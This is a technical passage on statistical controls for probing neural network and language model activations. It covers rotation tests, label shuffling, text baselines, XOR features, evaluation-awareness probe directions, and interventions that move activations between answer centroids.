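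In *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine in two monkeys during an eye-movement task and labelled each trial by whether the monkey was in a period of high or low success. They then rotated each session's sequence of N labels by every possible shift, from 1 to N − 1 places, and recalculated the difference in average dopamine each time. They used ordinary shuffles when comparing large and small rewards, where they saw no temporal structure to preserve.

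A common formula for the p-value counts the real alignment as one of the possibilities:

p = (1 + number of shifts that score at least as high as the real alignment) / (1 + number of shifts)

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading*, used a two-sided rotation test to check whether tablet-camera measurements of people's eyes followed their brain activity. Each measurement covered 30 seconds and began 5 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring measurements shared 25 seconds of data. The link with one brain rhythm was significant in 28 of 48 people under ordinary correlation tests, which assume independent measurements, and in 11 under the rotation test.

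Murray and colleagues include shifts of a single trial, which barely change labels that come in long runs. Including these shifts can only make the test more conservative. Ko and colleagues exclude shifts of less than a minute, which left 87 to 239 shifts per person for their shortest series. The smallest possible p-value in those tests was therefore between 0.004 and 0.011.

The weak point of a rotation is the place where the end of the recording meets the beginning. If a signal drifts during the session, the rotated version has a jump there that the original doesn't have. In the worst case this makes the test useless. Take two unrelated signals that both rise steadily from start to finish. They correlate perfectly, and every rotation lowers the correlation. After a rotation by a fraction f of the session it is

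r = 1 − 6f(1 − f)

which falls to −0.5 when f is one-half. The real alignment beats every shift, and the test gives its smallest possible p-value for two signals that share nothing but a trend.

Ko and colleagues call their test approximate for this reason. They also tried cutting off the part that wraps around instead of moving it to the other end, which reduced the number of people with a significant result for a measure of arousal from 13 to 3. They didn't adopt this version, because it compares series of different lengths and they hadn't established how often it gives false positives, so the true number remains uncertain.

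Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids the wrap-around by always comparing segments of equal length. The test takes the central part of one series, leaving out N steps at each end, and compares it with every segment of the other series from N steps earlier to N steps later. Let m be the number of these 2N + 1 positions, including the unshifted one, with an association at least as strong as the unshifted one. If the series are independent and the second is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, then

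P(m ≤ M) ≤ M/(N + 1)

The obvious bound, M/(2N + 1), is about half as large and can fail. If the association has equally high peaks every N + 1 steps, each peak is the highest point within N steps on either side. One position in N + 1 then passes the test, which is more than the one in 2N + 1 that the bound allows. With N = 19, a researcher can claim p ≤ 0.05 only if the unshifted association is stronger than all the others. In Harris's simulations, this happened in 10 of 1,000 pairs of independent series and 869 of 1,000 pairs of related ones. The two rising signals no longer cause a false alarm in this test, because every pair of segments correlates perfectly, so zero shift doesn't stand out. But Harris's guarantee doesn't cover drifting series in general.

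These tests shift labels relative to measurements or predictions. For a trained probe, the researcher should also repeat the training after each shift. Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*. They trained neural networks on the brain activity of ten people watching a TV episode, to detect when particular characters or places were on screen. They then tested whether the networks could detect the same concepts while the people recalled the episode. As a control, they trained 100 networks on brain activity shifted in time relative to the episode. All 100 had a lower median score than the networks trained on correctly aligned data.

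In a language model, time is the position in the text, so rotation moves labels from the end of a text to the beginning and breaks any link between labels and position. A probe could then beat the control just by recognising positions. A researcher with many texts of the same length can instead swap whole label sequences between texts, which preserves the runs and the positions and avoids wrap-around.

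*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a control of this kind for small models trained on tasks such as following nested brackets. With label sequences exchanged, the probes scored almost exactly the same as the best guess from position alone. On the hardest of the three tasks, this baseline was 17.7%, the average control scores ranged from 17.5% to 17.9%, and the weakest probe for the real labels scored 93.8%.

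### Concepts with an order

Rotation treats all wrong labels as equally wrong, but with months of the year, June is a better answer than December for a text about May. If a researcher rotates the training labels by one month, an otherwise perfect probe will label every May text as June. Its accuracy is 0%, but its average error is one month, compared with three months for guessing. After a rotation by six months, the average error is six months, twice that of guessing. Averaged over all 12 rotations, including zero, the error is exactly three months, the same as for guessing.

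A linear order can mislead in a different way. *Fresh in Memory* reports fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets, one after another. The average activations for the six datasets lay on a straight line in the order of training. Linear probes distinguished early from late datasets with about 90% accuracy, even for names left out of the probes' training data.

Suppose the six averages lie at the points 1 to 6 on a line, and the first three datasets are labeled early and the last three late. In a rotation by one, each dataset takes the label of the next, and the last takes the label of the first. Datasets 1, 2 and 6 are now labeled early, with an average position of 3, and datasets 3, 4 and 5 are labeled late, with an average position of 4. A centroid probe trained on the rotated labels puts its boundary at 3.5. It would put the boundary in the same place if trained on the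 real labels, so the control scores 100% when tested on them.

With ordered concepts, a researcher should try shifts of every size and plot the error against the size of the shift. If the probe recovers the order, the error will be lowest at zero shift and rise gradually on both sides. For a single control score, random permutations are safer than a small shift.

### Rotating the activations

Rotating the activation space looks like a similar idea, but it doesn't test anything. If Q is a rotation and the researcher applies it to every activation, the centroids rotate too, and

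|Qh − Qμₖ| = |h − μₖ|

Rotating the training and test activations together keeps all distances the same, so the centroid probe makes the same predictions. Rotating only the test activations would ruin the score of almost any probe, whether it had learned a concept or memorised its examples.

Avidan and colleagues changed their probe's accuracy by applying a different rotation to each class. They then also rotated each class as a whole around the origin, which rearranged the centroids but had little further effect on accuracy. These rotations test which parts of the geometry matter for classification, not what a probe can do with meaningless labels.

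Compressing the activations isn't a control for labels either, because the compressed activations keep their real labels and a good probe should still score above chance on them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a probe on a random projection of the activations to 64 numbers, and describes it as a comparison with a compressed representation, not a chance baseline.

### Running the control

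For a question about memorisation, such as whether the country probe has learned individual people, the researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Split the people into a training group and a held-out group before any step that uses the labels. Set aside some questions about the training group as a second test set.
2. Put all the people in random order and record the random seed. Sorted and interleaved lists give misleading results.
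3. Shift the labels along this order. Give every question about a person the same new label, in the training set and in both test sets, and count how many people have kept their real label.
4. Repeat every step that used the real labels, including the choice of layer, penalty and directions, and train the probe again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 99 times with new random orders, so that the p-value can get as low as 0.01.
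6. Report the real accuracy, the average and range of the rotated accuracies, and the chance level for each test set. Compare the real score with the rotated scores as well as with chance, because held-out rotated scores can lie below it.

When labels come in runs, she replaces steps 2 and 3 with shifts in time. She should first remove slow trends, then leave out shifts shorter than a typical run. If she has enough sequences, she can exchange whole sequences instead.

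The table lists the most likely outcomes and what they mean:

| What the researcher rotates | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Class names in training and testing | Same score as with real labels | Expected for every centroid probe, so it is no evidence about the concept |
| Class names in training only | Real labels score high, rotations average below chance | Outputs and classes match, but the probe may have memorised its items |
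| Class names in training only | One rotation scores much higher than the real labels | The class names are probably out of step between training and testing |
| Labels across items, tested on familiar items | Close to the real score | Recognising items would be enough to produce the real score |
| Labels across items, tested on familiar items | Close to chance | The probe can't memorise these items well, so it reads the concept or something correlated with it |
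| Labels across items, tested on held-out items | At chance or somewhat below | Expected if the split works |
| Labels across items, tested on held-out items | Well above chance | The list order follows the real classes, or near copies of test items are in the training set |
| Labels along time | Real alignment beats nearly all shifts | The labels and activations match moment by moment, unless both follow a trend |
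| Labels along time | Many shifts score as high | Slow changes in both series could explain the real score |

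## Real correlations that label controls do not catch

Suppose that 80% of the people in the country task have names that point to their own country, and the names of the other 20% point to a different one. A probe that detects only the language of a name then gets 80% of new people right. Shuffling or rotating the labels doesn't expose it, because relabelling breaks the link between names and labels just as it breaks the link between citizenship and labels. The table compares this probe with one that reads citizenship but makes random errors on 20% of people:

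| Test on new people | Probe that reads names | Probe that reads citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 80% | 80% |
| Shuffled labels | 4% | 4% |
| Labels rotated across people | 4% | 4% |
| Real labels, only people with misleading names | 0% | 80% |

Only the last row separates the two, and it needs data in which names and citizenship come apart.

Real probes probably rely on a mixture of concept-specific and general features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which features inside a 1-billion-parameter Llama model contribute to linear probes for concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness. Some are specific to the concept, but others respond to city names, French text or common English function words. These general features aren't necessarily confounds, since a model may need them to compute the concept.

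### Wording

The easiest check is to train the same kind of classifier on the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses probes to predict facts about people in short stories, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. It compares them with a classifier trained on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The paper reports that the probes beat a shuffled-label control in all five models, but beat the text classifier in most layers only for the three largest.

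Even in those three models, the comparison gives the probes an advantage. In one story, a general orders a strike without knowing that workers are inside the building. The models reasoned step by step before judging the general, and the probes read the activation just before the judgement. By then a model may already have written that the general didn't know. The text classifier was given only the scenario, so a fairer baseline would include the reasoning too. A classifier given only the scenario also has to give the general and the soldier the same label, even though the soldier knew about the workers.

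Text baselines have been most damaging in research on benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. A probe might detect contamination if familiar texts leave a trace in the activations. WikiMIA, a popular dataset for testing this idea, contrasts Wikipedia texts from before a model's training cutoff with later ones. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained a classifier that used none of the model's layers, only averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts such as text length, and probabilities from a different model. It distinguished the two groups with about 85.5% accuracy, so a probe could do well on WikiMIA by recognising newer topics, whether or not the model had memorised anything. A shuffled-label control would not catch this, because such a probe's accuracy would still fall to 50% on shuffled labels.

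A probe can outperform a text classifier just because the text classifier has too many features to fit well, so the difference in their accuracy is not reliable evidence of memorisation. Braun tried using this difference to detect memorisation in simulated activations that contained no trace of it. When the text classifier had 96 features, as many as the activations had coordinates, the method wrongly reported contamination 3% of the time. With 1,200 text features, it did so 98.8% of the time. The extra features had reduced the text classifier's accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0%, because finding the right direction among more features takes more examples.

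Braun's alternative compares accuracy across layers using weights wₗ that add up to zero. If Aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer l and T is the text classifier's accuracy, then

Σ wₗ(Aₗ − T) = Σ wₗAₗ

so the size of the text baseline no longer matters. But differences in wording can also become easier or harder to read from layer to layer. To measure this, Braun splits texts that the model hasn't seen into two groups that differ in their wording, trains probes to distinguish them, and subtracts the resulting curve. On WikiMIA, this curve varied by up to 29.1 percentage points between layers.

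A simpler solution is to choose groups that a text classifier can't distinguish. Braun used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it on a random part of the test questions in PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Because the selection was random, the text classifier scored only 50.8% to 51.5%. Braun found no reliable sign of contamination, whether the model had seen the questions 7 times or 50 times. One of the four comparisons initially had a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the subtracted curve. A more sensitive probe might still find a trace.

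Text baselines, like probes, have to be simple to be useful, because a powerful enough classifier could find anything in the text. Word counts are a good baseline because they show how much of the score doesn't require understanding the text.

### Information already in the input

A related baseline uses the model's embeddings before any layer has processed them. In the country task, the last token's embedding can't serve as this baseline because it is the same for every question. Averaging the embeddings of all tokens in the question, as Braun does, avoids this problem. The average depends on which tokens occur but not on their order. If a probe on this average gets nearly 80% of countries right, the probe at layer 20 has added little beyond what the name's tokens already contain.

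A network with random weights is a stronger baseline, because its layers combine tokens without having learned anything. This baseline did surprisingly well when Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested it in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026). They gave language models recordings, such as muscle signals or a computer's power use, as digits, a plot or both, and asked which category each recording belonged to. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a class's members that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and averaged the scores over classes and six datasets.

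With both digits and plots, the models' own answers scored only 0.15 to 0.26, while linear probes on their activations scored 0.611 to 0.672. But a probe on a Llama model with random weights reached 0.583. With digits alone, the random network scored 0.572, higher than the trained Llama's 0.547 (or 0.563, the average of the six scores listed for the trained model). A regression on the digits themselves scored 0.411, so the random layers had made the categories easier for a probe to read.

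Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the models represent much more about time series than their answers suggest. The evidence is good for plots, where the trained Llama reached 0.678 and the random network scored the same as always guessing the most common class. The comparison for digits gives no reason to think that Llama's training helped. They tested only one set of random weights, and only for Llama, so the higher scores of the Mistral and Qwen models lack a matching baseline.

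### Correlated concepts

A researcher who knows which correlate to worry about can hold it fixed. For example, a probe that detects only the language of a name can't separate Argentines from Chileans if they all have Spanish names. If the probe still separates them, it must be detecting something else, such as citizenship or a surname that is more common in one of the two countries.

She can also shuffle labels only among people whose names are in the same language, as Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels within token positions. The gap between the real and shuffled scores then estimates how much the probe gains from information other than the name's language. A label control can therefore catch a correlate only if the researcher has thought of it and measured it.

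With several correlates, the groups soon become too small. *Beyond Decodability* deals with this by reversing the probe. Its Encoding Probe predicts activations from known features of the input, using ridge regression, and measures the share of variance that the prediction misses:

unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total variance of the activations

The researchers then leave out one feature, fit the regression again and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. In the country task, the features would be citizenship and the language of the name. If leaving out citizenship but keeping name language does not raise the unexplained variance, the activations contain no linear trace of citizenship beyond what name language predicts.

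For BERT, a language model from 2018, the researchers described each word with one set of features for its meaning and form and another for its grammatical role. Leaving out either set raised the unexplained variance, and leaving out meaning and form raised it more. This is evidence against the idea that probes for grammar only recognise words. However, the grammatical features also included word position and sentence length. BERT adds position information to its input, so position could account for some of the effect attributed to grammar.

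The method can also rank features differently from an ordinary probe. In the speech model wav2vec2, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but speech sounds contributed more to reconstructing the activations. After fine-tuning for speaker recognition, nearly all the variance in the top layers depended on who was speaking. A probe could still decode speech sounds there, but they contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. They may still matter, because a later layer can amplify a direction with little variance. The ranking also depends on how finely the researchers describe each feature.

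### Prompt format

Correlates can also enter through the prompts used to build a probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The usual method takes the difference in means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and put the same tasks in each.

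Directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37. Unrelated directions in such large spaces have cosines near zero, so the framings do have something in common. Averaging over more tasks won't isolate what they share, because it removes differences between tasks but not the framing, which is the same in every prompt of its class. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99.

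The choice of framing can reverse a study's conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and the awareness score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on which test framing was paired with which ordinary framing. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. In one case, Noël kept the test framing and changed only the ordinary one, and the correlation went from 0.94 to −0.82. A correlation over four models is weak evidence. The choice of test prompts doesn't explain the reversals, though, because each pair gave similar slopes on separate halves of the test set.

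The test set also has a wording problem. It contrasts multiple-choice questions about testing with real user requests, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUC of 0.993. With shuffled labels, the same classifier scores 0.515, so it easily passes the shuffled-label control even though it has no access to any model's activations.

Noël also tested directions that Manek had released in an earlier study, using two random controls. Each of Manek's directions is the average of 204 differences between paired prompts. The label-randomised control flips the sign of each difference at random:

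d = (s₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + sₙ(aₙ − bₙ))/n

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two prompts in pair i, and sᵢ is 1 or −1. The direction-randomised control uses random vectors that are about as similar between neighbouring layers as the real directions are. The score is the largest distance between the AUC and 0.5 at any layer.

Across four models and two prompt formats, the label-randomised directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published score. The published score exceeded this average by two standard deviations in only three of the eight cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the controls averaged 0.220 and 0.203. Random vectors gave similar results.

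These controls score so well because they randomise the direction but keep the real test labels. Even an arbitrary direction will partly separate two very different kinds of prompts. The score also uses the best layer and counts separation regardless of which kind of prompt scores higher. The controls therefore show what score a probe's direction has to beat. A direction that beats them could still be detecting multiple-choice formatting, so researchers also need to build and test directions with other templates. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine pairs of framings, even under favourable assumptions.

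### Arbitrary XOR features

Some probes succeed on labels that don't correspond to any sensible concept. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that linear probes can often decode the exclusive-or (XOR) of two unrelated yes/no features. The XOR is true when exactly one of the two features is true.

Marks took true and false statements about cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. At layer 14 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, linear probes almost perfectly decoded the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "is negated", which the model has no obvious reason to compute.

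Separate directions for the two features wouldn't be enough. Write the features as a and b, each 1 or −1. A linear probe then computes

score(a, b) = αa + βb + c

and therefore

score(1, 1) + score(−1, −1) = 2c = score(1, −1) + score(−1, 1)

To decode the XOR, the probe needs negative scores for the two cases on the left and positive scores for the two on the right, which is impossible if the sums are equal. It can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Near-perfect accuracy means that the activations also vary along a third direction, which depends on the combination of the two features. When Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, a linear probe could no longer tell them apart, but the XOR with "Alice" remained decodable.

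If a probe can decode such combinations, decodability alone doesn't identify the concepts a model has formed. These combinations also create a risk for probes trained on narrow data. Suppose truth has strength A along one direction, and the XOR of truth and "Alice" has strength B along another. If all the training statements start with "Alice:", the two features are indistinguishable, and a centroid probe uses both. Its margin is proportional to A² + B². On statements starting with "Bob:", the XOR has the opposite sign, so the margin becomes proportional to A² − B². If the two directions are equally strong, the probe does no better than guessing. If the XOR is half as strong as truth, the probe still works, but its margin is 60% of what it was on the "Alice:" statements.

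In Marks's tests, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements also worked on "Bob:" statements, which suggests that the XOR was weaker. Consistent with this, the name and the negation were clear in the main directions of variation in the activations, while the XOR appeared only in directions with less variance. Probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

Marks next checked whether XORs arise by chance in any large network by comparing Llama 2 with a copy whose values were shuffled within each weight matrix. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but keeps the distribution of weights. Marks judged from the results that random mixing was not the explanation. But another researcher found in a simulation that XORs were decodable from small random networks when the inputs represented each feature redundantly, so Marks's comparison doesn't settle the question.

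Early replications were mixed. One attempt on a different model combined the Alice/Bob label with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, which a probe could reach without an XOR direction. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only at the last layer, at step 16,000 of training. These informal checks suggest that the effect depends on the model, the layer and the features.

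A model can't represent every possible XOR of its features. A theorem by Forster implies that decoding the XOR of every subset of n independent features takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, n can be at most 24, far fewer features than researchers expect a language model to have.

Later work makes the puzzle less strange. One idea is interference. If the model computes two features with some of the same attention heads or neurons, each feature looks slightly different when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. *Compressed Computation* gives a concrete example from a toy network that learned to compute whether pairs of inputs are both on. The same neurons also made the XOR decodable, although the network had no use for it. The paper gives the readout weights on four groups of neurons:

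| Readout | Group A | Group B1 | Group B2 | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 4 | −4 | 8/3 | −8/3 |
| XOR of both inputs | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 |

The XOR weights form a vector about 2.4 times as long as the basic feature's. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either direction will rely mostly on the basic feature. This would explain why probes often transfer even when XORs are decodable. But this explanation is based on a toy network, and nobody has shown that Llama's XORs arise in the same way.

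Researchers can protect a probe against a particular XOR by including all four combinations of its two features equally often in the training data. The XOR is then unrelated to the label and averages out of the centroids. But they can't do this for every feature of a text, so they also have to test the finished probe on different data.

### Transfer to new topics and wordings

If a probe works on a new topic, its success can't come from correlations found only in the topic it was trained on. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* tests for this by training probes on seven of eight scenario types and testing them on the eighth. The probes for intention and duty came close to 90% accuracy in the larger models. That figure also includes results on stories from an online forum, which the researchers split at random into training and test sets, so it doesn't only measure how well the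 probes work on new types of scenario.

What a successful transfer shows depends on which correlates change between the two datasets. If a researcher trains the country probe on writers and tests it on athletes, names still indicate country, so a probe that reads names will still transfer. Testing it on people whose names suggest the wrong country is a better test, even if they are all writers. Changing the wording likewise helps only if it breaks the link between the label and the features a text classifier could use. Researchers can check this by running the text classifier on the same transfer test. If a classifier that uses word counts transfers as well as the probe, the test has not ruled out wording as the explanation for the probe's success.

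Some correlates accompany a concept almost everywhere. True statements about well-known facts, whether in geography or chemistry, tend to be more probable as text, and most people believe them. A probe for what people believe would therefore transfer between many topics but fail on popular misconceptions. Mallen and Belrose's sums avoided this problem because the fine-tuned model answered incorrectly whenever Bob's name appeared, so a probe for the model's answers would have failed on those sums.

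Failed transfer is harder to interpret. The probe may have learned a correlate, or a mixture of the concept and an XOR. The activations may also have shifted as a whole, so that the direction still ranks examples correctly but the old threshold no longer fits. Reporting AUC as well as accuracy reveals such a shift. Finally, there may be a shared direction that one dataset isn't enough to identify, which may be why Cho and colleagues' probes transferred better after training on several datasets together.

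Even perfect transfer across topics, wordings and templates tells us only that a direction reliably follows the concept, not that the model uses it.

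## Moving activations between centroids to test whether the model uses them

Rana moved activations from one answer centroid to another to test whether models use these centroids. Rana had already run most of the checks described so far on the same data, so the study is a good one to follow from start to finish.

### Questions, answers and centroids

Rana put 2,256 factual questions to four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The answers came from a closed set of 62 countries, cities, languages and sports, so each answer was correct for many questions. Models answer questions about famous subjects much more accurately than questions about obscure ones, so Rana drew roughly equal numbers of subjects from three bands of popularity, measured by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. Each model also answered 4,323 reworded questions and four multiple-choice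 versions of each original question, with the options in a different rotation each time, for a total of 15,603 prompts per model.

Rana recorded the activation at the last position of each prompt, at every layer, and split the data by subject. Each centroid is the average of the training activations for one answer the model gave, correct or not. An answer got a centroid only if the model had given it to at least five training questions about at least three subjects. Before measuring distances, Rana whitened the activations, keeping the 128 directions with the most variance. This whitening divides by the overall variation, including the differences between answers, whereas LDA uses only the variation within classes.

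Rana calls the accuracy of this centroid probe "readability". It is the share of test questions whose activation lies nearest to the centroid of the answer the model gave.

### The jump at one layer

In Llama-3.1-8B, readability rises from 32% to 71% within a single layer. All four models have such a jump, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. The onset layer is the first layer where readability is at least halfway from chance to its maximum. Rana located it without using the test questions, by building centroids from half of the training subjects and measuring readability on the other half.

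At 90% of the model's depth, readability is 89% to 94% for countries, cities and languages, and 63% to 90% for sports. The jump is also much smaller for sports. Rana can't tell whether this is because sports aren't names or because there are at most ten of them, all from one type of question.

Readability fell to between 6% and 8% when Rana shuffled answers between facts of the same kind, giving all wordings of a fact the same answer, as in a control task. Because the data is split by subject, the low score confirms only that the split works.

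The question-text control is more informative. In it, Rana replaced the activations with weighted counts of the two- to four-character sequences in the question, reduced to 256 dimensions. Readability was only 11% to 18%, even though such sequences should pick up Japanese or Spanish names quite well. A stronger text classifier might do better, but it would have to improve a lot to reach 71%.

Rana also tested whether the centroids depend on the type of question. A country's centroid built only from citizenship questions still identifies that country when the question is about a town or a film. The rewordings had to name the subject but couldn't mention any candidate answer or a related word such as "Argentine". Rana concludes that after the onset, activations with the same answer lie near the same centroid whatever the question was.

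Rana also tested another explanation, that the centroids just record which word the model is about to output. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the final activation with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Rana removed all the directions spanned by the answer words' output vectors, refitted the whitening and could still read the centroids. For comparison, Rana also removed the same number of random directions.

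### From one centroid to another

Suppose the model wrongly answers that Aníbal Ponce was a citizen of Chile. The intervention adds the difference between two centroids to the activation at the end of the question:

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

Here c_right is Argentina's centroid and c_given is Chile's. Rearranging gives

h′ = c_right + (h − c_given)

so the activation keeps its own offset from the centre of its class, and only the centre changes. Rana made the change once, while the model was reading the prompt, and then let it generate its reply normally. The test covered seven depths, from 20% to 90% of the network.

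Moving an activation towards the right centroid almost never makes the model give the right answer before the onset. The moves start to work after the onset, and late in the network they succeed in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for random moves of the same length.

The random moves show that not every large disturbance corrects the answer, but they are a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the direction to the correct centroid, so a random move covers less than 2% of the distance to it.

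A harder objection is that the right answer may already be the model's second choice. Moving the activation away from Chile might then be enough to make the model answer Argentina, wherever the activation ended up. Rana's data make this plausible. Some wrong answers are "near misses", meaning that the model picks the right option when the same question is multiple choice. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid has a median rank of 1 to 2 for near misses, compared with 4 to 8 for other wrong answers.

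The correct answer may already be the model's runner-up, so Rana moved the activation to the centroid of a random third answer of the same kind, such as Japan, which has no particular reason to be the runner-up. For 200 questions that each model answered correctly, Rana also moved the activation to the centroid of another answer. The finding that a move to another centroid changes the reply therefore doesn't depend on correcting mistakes.

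A corrected answer also isn't evidence that the model had the right answer available before the move, because the researcher used her own knowledge of the answer to choose Argentina's centroid, and the move added that information to the model. The centroids' ranks, measured without any move, are better evidence of what the model had available. They distinguish near misses from other wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82. The right answer's rank in the model's final output does about as well (0.77 to 0.82), while the model's confidence in its reply does worse (0.49 to 0.66).

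### Readable before the onset, but not movable

Just before the jump, the centroid probe is right for 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's test questions. This is several times its accuracy with shuffled answers and well above the question-text control, so the answer is already decodable to some extent. But moving the activation at that point almost never produces the right answer. If Rana had run only the probe, the early centroids would have looked like a weaker version of the late ones.

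Rana tested whether the early moves fail only because they are too small, using 224 wrong answers from Llama-3.2-1B and rescaling every move to a fixed share of the typical activation length at its layer. Moves before the jump still almost never worked.

More likely, attention hasn't yet brought the answer to the last position. Suppose the early activation represents Chile with strength 1, and attention at the onset layer adds Chile with strength 5. Replacing the early Chile signal with Argentina leaves Argentina at 1 and Chile at 5, so the model still answers "Chile". The early signal may also lie along directions that later layers don't use. Either way, the failure is limited to this position and this kind of move, and the model could still be using the same information at the person's name.

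Early layers can be steered in other ways. Nadaf subtracted the mean activation on prompts with no examples from the mean on prompts with 15 worked examples of a task. Adding this vector at the last position got models to perform tasks such as giving antonyms, and it worked best in layers 2 to 8. The answer could be decoded with the models' output vectors only from layer 28 onwards. The steering vectors seem to specify the task for later layers, because even those with over 90% steering accuracy didn't point towards sensible answer words. Specifying the task can help before the model has retrieved anything, but the answer it retrieves later can outweigh one inserted that early.

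In 10 of Nadaf's 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the answer couldn't be decoded with the output vectors at any layer. A small neural network could decode it in five of those ten. With Rana's early centroids, the readout succeeded but the intervention failed. Whether a readout succeeds therefore doesn't predict whether an intervention will.

### Why late moves should succeed

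At 90% depth, the 32-layer Llama has only about three layers left, so moving an activation from one centroid to another there may do little more than set the output answer directly.

The extreme case is a move after the last layer. Let u_right and u_given be the output vectors for the first tokens of the two answers, and let

m(h) = (u_right − u_given) · h

If the reply begins with the answer, the model prefers the right answer to the given one when m is positive. Rana sorted the training questions by the answer the model gave. After the last layer, m is therefore negative for every question in the given answer's class and positive for every question in the right answer's class. Call the two averages −a and b. The move changes m to

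m(h′) = m(h) + a + b

An average wrong answer starts at −a and ends at b, so the right answer overtakes the given one. If a and b are equal, the move fails to achieve this only for questions where the model preferred the wrong answer more than twice as strongly as usual. (The final normalisation doesn't affect the argument, because it rescales m without changing its sign.)

So the way Rana built the centroids almost guarantees a high success rate at the very end, even if they contain only the words to be output. When activations are moved at an earlier layer, the result depends more on what the remaining layers do with them. A given success rate just after the onset is therefore better evidence that the model uses the centroids than the same rate at 90% of the depth.

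Rana removed the answer words' output directions only for the readability test, so the removal doesn't answer this question. A researcher could remove the same directions from the move between centroids and check whether the model still changes its answer.

### A plan to say a word

Moving an activation to another centroid, even well before the end, may change only which word the model will output. In Rana's experiment, moving to Argentina's centroid should make the model output "Argentina" whether the centroid represents the concept of the country or only the upcoming word.

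Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, describe an experiment where the predictions differ more. They gave a model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation at "Germany" with one from "France". The answer changed from "Berlin" to "Paris". A plan to say "France" would not have produced "Paris", so either later computation treated the new activation as information about a country, or the activation already contained the capital. Across 12 models, the swap worked in a median of 55% of cases when the new activation came from the same model. When it came from a different model and the researchers had rotated and rescaled it to fit, the median was 41%.

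This intervention is cruder than Rana's because it replaces the whole activation, including any information about which word was there. Before the first layer, it would be the same as editing the prompt. A centroid version could combine the strengths of both. The researcher would use citizenship questions to compute the centroids for Argentina and Chile, subtract the Chile centroid from the Argentina one, and add the difference while the model answers a question about the capital of Ponce's country. If the model answered "Buenos Aires", that would be evidence that the difference represents a concept of the country, whereas "Argentina" would be evidence that it represents a plan to say the word.

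The two possibilities may overlap, though. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presents evidence that models have a special set of representations for concepts they are ready to put into words, and that they also use these for internal reasoning. If so, a representation that prepares the model to say "Argentina" could also be the one it reasons with.

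### Reaching the right answer by an unusual route

A successful move shows that the change is sufficient to produce the answer. It doesn't follow that the model normally reaches the answer this way, because the moved activation may be unlike any that real text produces. (Whether the model needs the direction is a separate question, which calls for removing it.)

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example in which a difference-in-means move succeeds through a unit that no natural input activates. The network has four inputs and three units:

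unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

It answers A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the centroids is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two B activations gives these results:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
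| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, moved: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, moved: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Centroid of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

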